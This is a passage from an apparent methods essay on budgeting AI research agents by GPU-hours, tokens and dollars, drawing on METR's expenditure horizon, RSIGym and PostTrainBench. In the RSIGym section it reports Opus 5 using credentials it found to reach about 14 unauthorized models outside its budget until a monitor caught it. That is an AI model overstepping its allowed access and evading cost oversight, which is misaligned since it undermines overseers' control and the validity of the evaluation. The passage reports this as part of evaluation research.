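A GPU-hour cap does not limit tokens, so a model can use the long waits for its experiments to think more. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of this extra thinking by running Opus 5.0 at different reasoning settings with the same cap of 40 GPU-hours. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at the low setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then changed the harness so that the model could not go idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. With this change, the model searched the literature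 more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early.

Compared with Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting, this version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient and cost 53% more in total. The interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved compute efficiency. But the three ordinary settings show the same trend, and the effect is plausible because a researcher who can predict the outcome of an experiment doesn't need to run it.

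Taken at face value, a factor of 1.38 means reaching the same score in 29 GPU-hours instead of 40, which is a pure gain on a GPU-hour axis. But at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the 11 hours saved are worth less than $30, while the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run, judging by their other cost figures. The extra thinking would pay for itself only if a GPU-hour were worth about $13 or more.

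### Whether experiments are the scarce input

The argument for ignoring tokens is that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. Pakhomov and colleagues estimate that the run in which Opus 5.5 trained all nine methods to the end used about $2 of tokens and $520 of GPU time. GPU time also made up most of the cost of the campaign by Zhou and colleagues. A laboratory with a fixed number of GPUs cannot always buy more at the market price, so a model that gets twice as much out of each experiment is about as good for it as a second cluster.

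The argument is much weaker for small experiments, including those in *TasteVal*. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which 40 GPU-hours account for about $100. Nearly two-thirds of the money therefore went on tokens, which the budget does not count. These include tokens used by the coding agent and the models that monitored the exchange, as well as by the model under test. A GPU-hour budget also omits the cost of human thinking. The average expert attempt cost $9,123 under the same cap, mostly in salary.

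Uncounted tokens distort a comparison most when one agent uses far more of them than another. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares a team of agents with single-agent systems on a set of biomedical problems, with the same computing for experiments, one H100 per task. The team used more tokens than the single-agent system Autoresearch, though within the same order of magnitude. A higher score for the team shows that it chose better experiments for its GPU, but a single agent might have done as well with as many tokens for planning.

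Leaving out tokens matters more when the experiments are small. When a run costs $520 in GPU time and $2 in tokens, using ten times as many tokens raises the total by less than 4%. When tokens are two-thirds of the cost, doubling them raises the total by two-thirds, and reporting only GPU-hours leaves out most of the user's cost.

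## Tokens: counting the model's own work

A token budget counts the language model's input, reasoning and output, which GPU-hours leave out. Providers return token counts with each response, so the harness only has to add them up. But evaluators count different kinds of tokens, and their totals for the same run can differ by a factor of 25 or more.

### Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens

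Input tokens are the text the model reads, such as the task description and the results of its commands. Output tokens are the text it writes. They include reasoning tokens, which the model uses to work through a problem before it answers or issues a command. Users often don't see these reasoning tokens.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole history each time. The request for the thirtieth turn, for example, includes the text of the first 29. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that worked this way in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, with every earlier prompt and response resent unchanged.

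Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the results of processing a passage and reusing them when the next request begins with the same text. Input tokens handled this way are called cached tokens, or cache reads, and providers charge much less for them than for new input.

### What rereading adds up to

Suppose that a run has 50 turns and each adds 4,000 tokens to the history. That makes 200,000 new tokens. But the model reads 4,000 tokens on the first turn, 8,000 on the second and 200,000 on the last, so in total it reads

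4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 4,000 × 1,275 = 5,100,000 tokens

In a run of 50 equal turns with 200,000 new tokens in total, the model reads 5.1 million tokens, because at each turn it rereads all the earlier ones. This is 25.5 times the number of new tokens. For a run of *n* equal turns the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so it grows with the length of the run. A run of 100 turns has twice as many new tokens, 400,000, but the model reads about four times as many, 20.2 million.

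Some evaluators count only output tokens. If the model wrote 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens in each turn, the 50-turn run used 50,000 tokens by that count, compared with 200,000 for all new text and 5.1 million for everything the model read.

The proportions in this invented example are realistic. Cache reads make up 4.9 million of the 5.1 million tokens, or 96%, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found the same share in the input of coding agents repairing bugs. The example's model reads 102 tokens for each one it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens over the firm's whole set of tests, a ratio of 103.

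The size of the gap between two agents can depend on which tokens are counted. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares a period of work with Claude Opus to one with GLM, which ran on local hardware. The two periods produced similar amounts of code. Opus wrote four times as many tokens as GLM (20.2 million against 5.06 million) but read 17 times as many (15.31 billion against 900 million).

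Counting everything the model reads puts agents that work in small steps at a disadvantage, because the model rereads the history on every turn. An agent that adds 200,000 tokens in 50 turns of 4,000 reads 5.1 million tokens in total, while one that adds the same amount in 10 turns of 20,000 reads only 1.1 million. Stopping to check its work five times as often therefore raises an agent's count almost fivefold. The total also depends on the harness. Replacing the history with a short summary after turn 25 would cut the 5.1 million to about 2.6 million. At 4,000 new tokens per turn and with no summary, a cap of one million tokens would end the run after 21 turns if it covered all reading, but after 250 if it covered only new tokens.

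Counting only fresh tokens avoids these problems but leaves out rereading, which also takes computation. The best solution is to report each kind of token separately. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), in which research agents develop interpretability tools, does this for each run. It lists fresh tokens and cache reads in separate columns and warns that the two are not comparable as measures of computation.

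### Why equal counts are not equal work

Models use a tokenizer to split text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The count can change even between two versions of a model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison also quotes a figure of about 30% more tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6.

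The increase in practice may be at the top of Anthropic's range or above it. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* estimates it at 32 to 34% for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45% for shorter ones. The estimate is based on customer requests that OpenRouter passed on to model providers, so the texts compared were not identical.

If a tokenizer produced 30% more tokens for the same text, each turn in the example would add 5,200 tokens instead of 4,000. A cap of 200,000 new tokens would then end the run after 38 turns instead of 50, even though the agent was doing the same work. An evaluator who has the full text of the runs can correct for this by recounting it with one tokenizer, but can't recount reasoning text that the provider keeps hidden.

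Models also differ in how much computation they do per token. A common approximation is two operations per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and each active one contributes a multiplication and an addition. Many models use only part of their network for each token, and only the parameters in that part are active. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, one of the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, so it needs about 70 billion operations per token. A model with 7 billion parameters, all active, needs about 14 billion. It can process five million tokens with the computation that Qwen3-Coder needs for one million.

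The approximation leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the history, so the approximation is too low for the late turns of a long run. It also can't be used for many leading models, because their parameter counts aren't public. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

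An agent may pass part of its work to subagents, so the token count should include every model that works for the agent. Suppose a subagent reads 100,000 tokens of log files and returns a 1,000-token summary. If the evaluator counts only the main agent's tokens, the count is 99,000 lower than if the main agent had read the files itself. The gap grows with each later turn on which the main agent would have reread them.

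It is less clear how to count tokens from models that are part of the task. In *Agentic-imodels*, a second model, GPT-4o, tests the tools that the agent builds. The paper lists GPT-4o's tokens separately from the agent's and only estimates them, at 1,050 per call. The separation is sensible because GPT-4o's tokens measure the amount of testing rather than the agent's own work.

### Tokens and dollars per task

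Artificial Analysis publishes output tokens and cost per task for many models. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests in areas such as office work, coding and science. Few of these tests resemble a long machine-learning project, so the figures show how models use tokens in general rather than what a research agent would use. The figures below come from three Artificial Analysis publications from 2026, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* and *Gemini 4 Argon*. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

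| Published in 2026 | Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 15,000 | $1.04 |
| 9 September | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| 9 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | 78,000 | $7.63 |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | 62,000 | $3.98 ($1.99 with launch discount) |

The July row can't be compared with the others because the Index changed in between. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 47, and its cost per task had risen to $1.99 even though OpenAI had lowered its token prices. The Index changed again on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several tests. GPT-6 Astra then went from 53 points at $3.26 per task to 57 points at $6.24.

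The three September models have the same score, so the table shows how many output tokens each used to reach that score and how much each cost. Fable 5.1 is the highest on both measures. Argon uses 2.3 times as many output tokens as Astra, but it costs 22% more at the standard price and 39% less with the discount.

Newer models can also use more tokens and still be cheaper and faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores one point higher than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses about 15% more output tokens per task, but costs 17% less ($6.44 against $7.76) and takes about 21 minutes instead of 36, because Google charges less per token and runs the model faster.

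A count of output tokens can also miss savings on input. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol costs 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though it uses roughly 10 to 30% more output tokens and the prices for new input and output are the same. The saving must therefore come from fewer input tokens, more use of the cache or the larger discount OpenAI now gives on cached tokens.

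Such differences affect which models count as efficient. A model is on the efficient frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less spend. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the frontier when spend is measured in dollars, but Meta drops out when it is measured in output tokens.

### The case for tokens

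The main advantage of tokens is that a count stays valid. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens, the cost of repeating an old run fell, but its token count stayed the same. Busy servers and fast modes change how long a run takes, but not how many tokens the same work needs. An evaluator can therefore compare a new token curve with one from last year if the model, harness and counting method are the same.

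Token use also depends on the model. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved as on the 100 that all of them failed, so heavy token use was largely a trait of the model and not a result of attempting harder problems. But a single run is a poor measure of that trait. Across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest and could be 30 times as high.

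In the same study, the runs that used the most tokens were no more accurate than runs with mid-range token use, and agents in those runs more often went back to view and edit the same files. A higher cap may still help. Agents use more tokens when they get stuck, so high-token runs would tend to score poorly even if the extra tokens sometimes rescued them. To measure how much extra tokens help, an evaluator has to vary the cap.

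Agents may need help planning under such a cap. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions were systematically too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). A harness that enforces a token cap should therefore show the agent how many tokens it has used so far.

### The case against tokens

The most serious objection to token budgets for research agents is that they leave out the compute used by experiments. A command of 50 tokens can start a training job that holds 32 GPUs for a week, or 5,376 GPU-hours. In the campaign by Zhou and colleagues, the model's own work was only 9% of the cost, so a token budget would have left the other 91% unlimited. An agent with only a token cap benefits from writing one short script that tries a thousand settings, even if some thought would have shown that five were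 enough. A token cap on research tasks therefore needs a cap on GPU-hours beside it, unless the experiments use so little compute that it hardly matters.

The other objection is that tokens compare poorly across model families, for the reasons above.

### Where token counts are safest

Tokens are safest for comparing one model with itself at several token caps, with the same harness and the same limit on experiments. The tokenizer and the number of active parameters then stay constant, and any counting mistake affects all points on the curve similarly. The UK AI Security Institute's curves of score against tokens can be read this way, one model at a time. Tokens also work for comparing two harnesses around the same model, if the count includes subagents and lists cached tokens separately. Comparing two versions of a model is riskier, and the evaluator should first check whether the tokenizer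 has changed.

The figures that Artificial Analysis gives for GPT-6 Astra at five effort settings, on the Index as it stood after October, are close to such a comparison. The settings are not caps, but they change how many tokens the model uses:

| Effort setting | Output tokens, whole Index (millions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 | 52 |
| High | 25.6 | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 | 55 |
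| Max | 54.3 | 57 |

Going from low to medium takes 77% more output tokens and adds nine points, while going from extra high to max takes 68% more and adds only two. The model is the same throughout, so differences in tokenizer or model size can't explain the much smaller gain.

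## Dollars: putting model use, experiments and human labour on one scale

A dollar budget can cover a model's tokens, the GPU time of its experiments and human labour, so an evaluator can compare an agent with the researchers who might do the same work. But the total depends on which costs the evaluator includes and at what prices, so two careful evaluators can reach very different figures for the same run.

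### The cost of a run

In full, a run costs

*C* = Σ *pₖNₖ* + *rG* + *wH*

Here *Nₖ* is the number of tokens of kind *k*, such as new input, cached input or output, and *pₖ* is the price per token of that kind. *G* is the number of GPU-hours and *r* is the rental rate per GPU-hour. *H* is the number of hours people work on the task and *w* is their hourly wage. An evaluator can add CPU time or paid web searches in the same way.

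Suppose an agent uses $40 of tokens and 60 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, and a researcher spends two hours supervising it at $150 an hour. The run costs $40 + $150 + $300 = $490. An evaluator who ignores the supervision would report $190, and one who counts only tokens would report $40.

### Token prices

The price of cached input has a large effect on the cost of long runs, because most of an agent's input is cached. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EverMine*, had agents search for trading signals in cryptocurrency data and charged them for tokens by a fixed price list. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they used the official prices per million tokens: $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. At these prices, the 50-turn run from the previous section, with 200,000 tokens of new input, 4.9 million of cached input and 50,000 of output, costs about 7 cents. If the evaluator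 charged all input at the full rate, the run would cost 80 cents.

The saving from caching varies by model. On the price list that Li and colleagues used for their other model, Qwen3.8-27B, cached input costs a fifth of the normal rate instead of a fiftieth, so caching makes the same run about four times cheaper instead of eleven. For Jaffe and Sherburn, caching cut API costs about fivefold.

An evaluator who runs a model on local hardware must also choose between the provider's list price and the cost of the hardware. Li and colleagues ran Qwen themselves and compared the two for one day's work. Four A800 GPUs at 1.60 yuan an hour each cost 154 yuan, while the day's tokens would have cost 266 yuan at list price. They therefore charged the agents 60% of the list price, so a $10 cap bought tokens with a list price of almost $17. The hardware rate was for a low-priority allocation, and at about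 2.76 yuan per GPU-hour the two costs would have been equal.

Prices also change, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. An evaluator can use one dated price list for all agents and publish the token counts, so that others can recalculate the totals later.

### GPU rates, wages and missing costs

For GPU time, the evaluator has to choose a rental rate and whether to charge for every hour a GPU is reserved or only the hours it is busy. A laboratory that owns its GPUs pays no rent, but an agent using them delays other experiments. If those experiments are worth more than the market rental rate, that rate is too low a price for the agent's GPU time.

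Labour has no single price either. METR uses $150 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $300,000 for about 2,000 hours a year. An employer also pays for benefits and office space, so the full cost is higher. When agents and experts do the same task separately, labour can be the largest cost in the comparison. In *TasteVal*, an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an average expert attempt cost $9,123.

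When researchers use agents heavily, wages can be the smaller part of the cost. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, or about 5% of the combined total.

Some dollar budgets leave out a term of the formula. *ResearchGym* gave its main agent $10 for API calls and 12 hours on an A100 GPU, but did not price the GPU time. Even at $1 an hour, that time would have cost $12, more than the whole dollar budget. The paper also lists a budget of about $123 for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that needs 640 GB of GPU memory for 8 to 32 hours. Eight 80 GB GPUs at $2.50 an hour each would cost $160 for the shortest of these runs, so the $123 presumably leaves out GPU time too.

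### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to summarise an agent's score-at-budget curve by comparing it with a human one. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. With less money the agent achieves more, and with more money the human does. If *s*_A(*x*) and *s*_H(*x*) are the improvements that the agent and the human make with *x* dollars, the horizon is

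*x*\* = sup { *x* ≥ 0 : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*) }

or, in words, the largest budget at which the agent still keeps up.

This definition assumes that the agent's curve flattens sooner than the human's. METR uses apple picking to explain why it might. An agent that can reach only the low apples may collect them more cheaply than a human, but a second $1,000 buys little because the low apples are gone. The horizon should then be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on. Earlier human work should shorten it less, because humans pick high and low apples alike.

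METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

### What a 1% speed-up costs in human labour

To draw the human curve, METR needed to know how much work the records had taken. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent between 5 and 40 hours on each of six records. The total was 142 hours for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

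METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they tended to be too low. It estimated about seven hours for one record that had taken the contributor 40. METR therefore multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, the ratio of the contributors' total hours to the model's total on the six records. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

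The 95% interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, so this source of error alone could put the figure anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The shape of the curve is better supported than its slope. A 1% speed-up seems to have taken about the same effort when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half minutes, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

### Agent runs of up to $10,000

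Six models then worked on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. The harness prompted agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished without trying very hard.

Noise inflates the running best, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The re-runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their horizons are $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final speed-up of about 1%.

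These gains are modest, equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer considered some of the agents' changes too brittle to accept, such as freezing part of the network once the model had almost reached the target. The acceptable changes made up about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. If only these changes counted, the final speed-ups would be about 0.9% and 0.5%, and the horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

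Stronger models have come out since July, so the horizons above don't show the current state of the art. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations from November.

### How much depends on the price of human work

METR recalculated the two best horizons with a lower and a higher human cost. At the horizon, the agent's speed-up equals what humans would achieve for the same money, so each result also gives a point on the agent's curve. For example, if humans cost $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, a horizon of $3,300 means a speed-up of 3,300/2,500 = 1.32%. The table shows these speed-ups in brackets.

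| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead at $1,000. This reversal means little because the two speed-ups differ by 0.04 percentage points, or about three hundredths of a second of training time. The change in horizon length is more important, since raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes the horizon of Opus 4.8 more than 27 times as long.

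METR makes two arguments for the measure despite this sensitivity. One is that an error in the human cost should affect all agents alike. Suppose that each agent's speed-up follows *s*_A(*x*) = *kx^r*, with *r* between 0 and 1, and that humans need *c* dollars for each 1%, so that *s*_H(*x*) = *x*/*c*. The curves cross where *kx^r* = *x*/*c*, which gives

*x*\* = (*kc*)^(1/(1 − *r*))

If two agents have the same *r*, the ratio of their horizons depends only on their values of *k*, and the human cost cancels out. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't fit this condition well. With a common *r*, their horizons would grow by the same factor, but between $1,000 and $2,500 one grows 27-fold and the other 14-fold.

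METR also argues that the speed-up at the crossing should be more stable than the dollar amount, because the agent's curve is flatter than the human line. The table supports this between $2,500 and $10,000, where the speed-up of Opus 4.8 rises only from 1.32% to 1.44%, but not below $2,500, where the agents' curves are still climbing and the speed-up grows elevenfold. METR thinks some yardstick is better than none, since it turns a whole curve into one number. That seems right, but the number should come with the human cost used to calculate it.

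### Leaving out GPU time

METR's comparison includes GPU time in the agents' curves but not in the human line. METR left it out because the two contributors, who set 25 records between them, had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. The six records they described had an average speed-up of 1.6%. If those are typical, GPU time adds $150 to $200 to the human cost of each 1% speed-up. Including it would lengthen the horizon of Opus 4.8 by roughly $200 to $300, so leaving it out makes little difference.

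Uncounted thinking time could matter more. One contributor estimated background work, such as mulling over ideas and discussing them with others, at about 500 hours over the year, spread across 18 records. By the same reasoning, this adds about 17 hours, or $2,550, to each 1%. The human cost would double, and the horizons would roughly double too, because the agents' curves are nearly flat at that point.

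GPU experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their 32 GPUs inefficiently. If METR had counted only API charges, a $10,000 run would have appeared to cost $1,000 to $3,000.

At METR's preferred human cost, the horizons would hardly change. Opus 4.8 reached 1.32% for $3,300 and ended at about 1.5%, which humans would need $3,750 to reach. Its horizon therefore can't exceed $3,750, however cheap its early progress looks. METR also says that cheaper experiments would shift the curves to the left without moving the crossing much.

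If humans need only $1,000 for each 1% of speed-up, leaving out GPU time moves Opus 4.8 from behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it, although neither agent has done anything differently. Opus 4.8 spent $3,300 to reach 1.32%. At most $990 of that would be API charges, assuming that experiments had taken their usual share by then. Humans would need $1,320 for the same speed-up, so Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $120 to at least $1,320. GPT-5.5's horizon rises from $160 to at least $920, but not much above $1,000, because its curve ends at about 1%.

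A comparison of what it costs to reach a fixed score would change at either human cost. If experiments account for 70 to 90% of what an agent spends to reach a given speed-up, counting only API charges understates its cost by a factor of roughly three to ten.

### When the curves do not cross

If an agent beats humans at every budget, the horizon is infinite and can no longer rank agents. METR expects this to happen eventually and suggests that evaluators then describe agents by the cost of a 1% improvement, as it does for humans. Evaluators could also divide the budget a human needs for a given score by the budget the agent needs, which gives a finite ratio for any score that both can reach.

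Even when the curves cross, the horizon can be unreliable if they cross at a shallow angle. The human line rises by 0.4 percentage points per $1,000. If the agent's curve is flat at the crossing, an error of 0.1 points in the agent's score moves the horizon by $250. If the agent's curve is rising by 0.3 points per $1,000, the same error moves the horizon by $1,000.

A buyer saves the most by spending less than the horizon on the agent, stopping where one more dollar buys the same improvement from the agent as from humans. At the horizon, which is $3,300 for Opus 4.8, the agent delivers what humans would deliver for the same money, so the buyer saves nothing. METR considers the maximum saving a somewhat better measure of the agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

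### The argument for money

METR's case for measuring budgets in money rests on four premises, of which the second is implicit:

1. The measure should help an AI laboratory choose between spending on researchers and spending on agents.
2. The laboratory can move money freely between salaries, tokens and GPU time, so it should compare what a dollar buys in each case.
3. Experiments are a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research, so the comparison must include them.
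4. Hours are a poor substitute, because the evaluator would have to convert the cost of experiments into hours of work.

Converting dollars into hours of human work is awkward. At $150 an hour, a $10,000 agent run equals 67 hours, but 47 to 60 of those hours represent the cost of GPU time. A reader who sees "67 hours" will probably imagine a week and a half of a researcher's work rather than a large hardware bill.

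The claim about experiments is true of the agents' runs but less true of the people in the same contest, one of whom told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. The share of the cost that goes on experiments therefore depends on who does the research as well as on the field. That is a good reason to include experiments, because leaving them out would hide one of the main differences between humans and agents.

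The assumption that a laboratory can move money freely is harder to accept. A laboratory can't always buy more GPUs at the market price, and it can't hire an experienced researcher for a single afternoon. Spending more money also only partly removes time constraints.

Laboratories rarely choose between humans alone and agents alone. METR acknowledges that people who use agents well should outperform both, and that measuring their curve would take an experiment. METR's pilot study with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is such an experiment, but it set the budget in active human hours. Converting its result to dollars would require adding each group's token and GPU costs to its wages.

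### Separate limits without exchange rates

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of prices by limiting most resources separately. Their agents could spend up to $10 on model use, submit up to 1,000 candidate signals and use up to 16 CPU core-hours, with further limits on output tokens, model responses, data written and active hours. A run had to stop when it reached any of these limits.

To compare runs partway through, Li and colleagues calculate how much of its limit a run has used for each resource and take the largest share:

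*B* = max { *Cⱼ*/*Lⱼ* }

where *Cⱼ* is the amount used of resource *j* and *Lⱼ* its limit. If an agent has used $4 of its $10, 300 of its 1,000 submissions and 12 of its 16 core-hours, the shares are 40%, 30% and 75%, so *B* is 75%. Elapsed time does not count towards *B*, because queues for the model and the evaluator affect it.

The formula sets no exchange rate, so nobody has to decide how many core-hours a submission is worth, but *B* is a poor measure of cost. A second agent that has used $7.50, 750 submissions and 12 core-hours also has a *B* of 75%, although it has used far more of everything except CPU time. Li and colleagues therefore also report results against each resource.

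The limits also influence the comparison, much as prices would. If the CPU limit were 10 core-hours instead of 16, the first agent would already have had to stop with $6 unspent, and an agent that calculates less and submits more would have the advantage. Li and colleagues compare runs by *B* only when the runs have the same limits. The method still uses some prices, since the $10 limit on model use converts new input, cached input and output into dollars.

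Li and colleagues asked whether agents do better when they can save and reuse what they have learned. Separate limits suit that question because both groups of agents need the same resources, but the comparison doesn't depend on what those resources are worth. But someone deciding whether to pay for more GPUs or more tokens needs a common scale.

### One visible budget for every service

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and charges almost everything to one account. Research agents try to improve a small language model and its harness on five benchmarks. Each run has a budget of $500, which the agents spend on services for training, running models, generating data, evaluating candidates and general computing. A service checks the balance before it starts work and records the cost afterwards. If the money runs out, even a training job in progress stops.

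The agent can see the price of each call and check its balance at any time, so deciding how to divide the money becomes part of the research task. It can give up some training to afford more evaluations, which separate limits on each would not allow. It also pays for a service only while that service is working, so it is not charged for idle GPUs while it thinks.

The table gives each agent's totals over five runs, one per benchmark, with a combined budget of $2,500. The score shows what share of the gap to a perfect result the agent closed, on average.

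| Research agent | Score | Spend | Elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.481 | $1,910 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | $2,084 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | $1,096 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | $1,343 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | $862 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | $162 | 16.0 |

All six agents had the same cap, but GPT-6 Sol used 6.5% of it and Opus 5.5 used 83%. DeepSeek scored higher than Astra and spent less, but it took twice as long, which a dollar figure does not show. With one run per benchmark, small differences in score may be due to chance.

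A larger budget did not reliably raise scores. Meng and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a budget of $1,000 each. Three scores improved, two of them only slightly. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six percentage points lower.

Meng and colleagues bill the research agent's own tokens separately, so the spend in the table covers what the agents bought for their experiments but not the cost of their own reasoning. This large omission favours agents with expensive tokens in the ranking by spend. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at $0.60 per million output tokens, would probably look even better if the table included the cost of these tokens.

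An agent may also exploit such a gap. In one run, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its workspace. It checked its balance before and after sending requests with them, saw no change, and tried to reach about 14 models this way, although the rules allowed only one as a source of training data. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from the results. The 15 successful requests would have cost six cents at list prices, but an undetected agent could have generated much of its training data outside the budget.

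## Matching agents whose runs differ in length

Two agents can have the same cap and use very different amounts of it. Suppose the cap is ten hours, and one agent stops after two while the other works for all ten. To compare them, the evaluator can carry the first agent's last score forward to hour ten, compare both agents at hour two, prompt the first agent to continue, or restart it and keep its best attempt. These methods measure different things and can rank the agents differently.

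### Early stopping in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to train a small base model, which has learned only to continue text, to do well on a particular test. There are 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. On the weighted average, the base models score 7.5% without further training, and the versions their developers trained to follow instructions score 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%.

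Many agents stopped long before the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex ran for an average of 53 minutes and scored 13.8% at its medium reasoning setting, and ran for an average of 99 minutes and scored 17.8% at its high setting. Rank and colleagues tried raising the cap to 20 hours but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

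Newer models tend to work for longer, but they still differ in how much of the allowed time they use. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of the allowed time on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, a much weaker model, used 8%. In 91% of runs, the agent ended the run itself by making a final submission.

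### Carrying the last score forward

If an agent with a ten-hour cap stops at hour two with a score of 40, carrying the score forward gives it 40 at every later hour up to the cap, as in the score-at-budget curve. This measures what users get if they run the agent once and take whatever it delivers within the cap, so the decision to stop counts as part of the agent's ability. Because the agent used only two of its ten hours, the evaluator should also report how much of the budget it used.

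Averaging only the runs still going is worse than carrying scores forward. Suppose two of an agent's four runs stop at hour two with a score of 60, while the other two continue and have a score of 40 at hour eight. The average at hour eight would be 40 if it included only the runs still going, but 50 if it included all four. The curve would appear to fall because the better runs had left the sample.

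An evaluator can also show which runs ended before the budget at which agents are compared. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The longest run lasted more than eight days, but Grok 4.6's best run lasted 0.6 days. An interactive chart compares each model's best run at a budget the reader chooses and greys out runs that ended before that budget.

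Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and, after 24 hours, extended the best one if it looked promising. This makes the long runs better than typical ones, so their average score on day three overstates what a new run would achieve by then.

### Comparing at the shorter length

The evaluator can instead compare both agents' scores at hour two. Both have then worked for the same time, but one may have planned for ten hours. As argued in the first section, a score taken partway through a long run can understate what the agent would achieve under a short cap, but Cole and colleagues found a case where such a score is probably too high.

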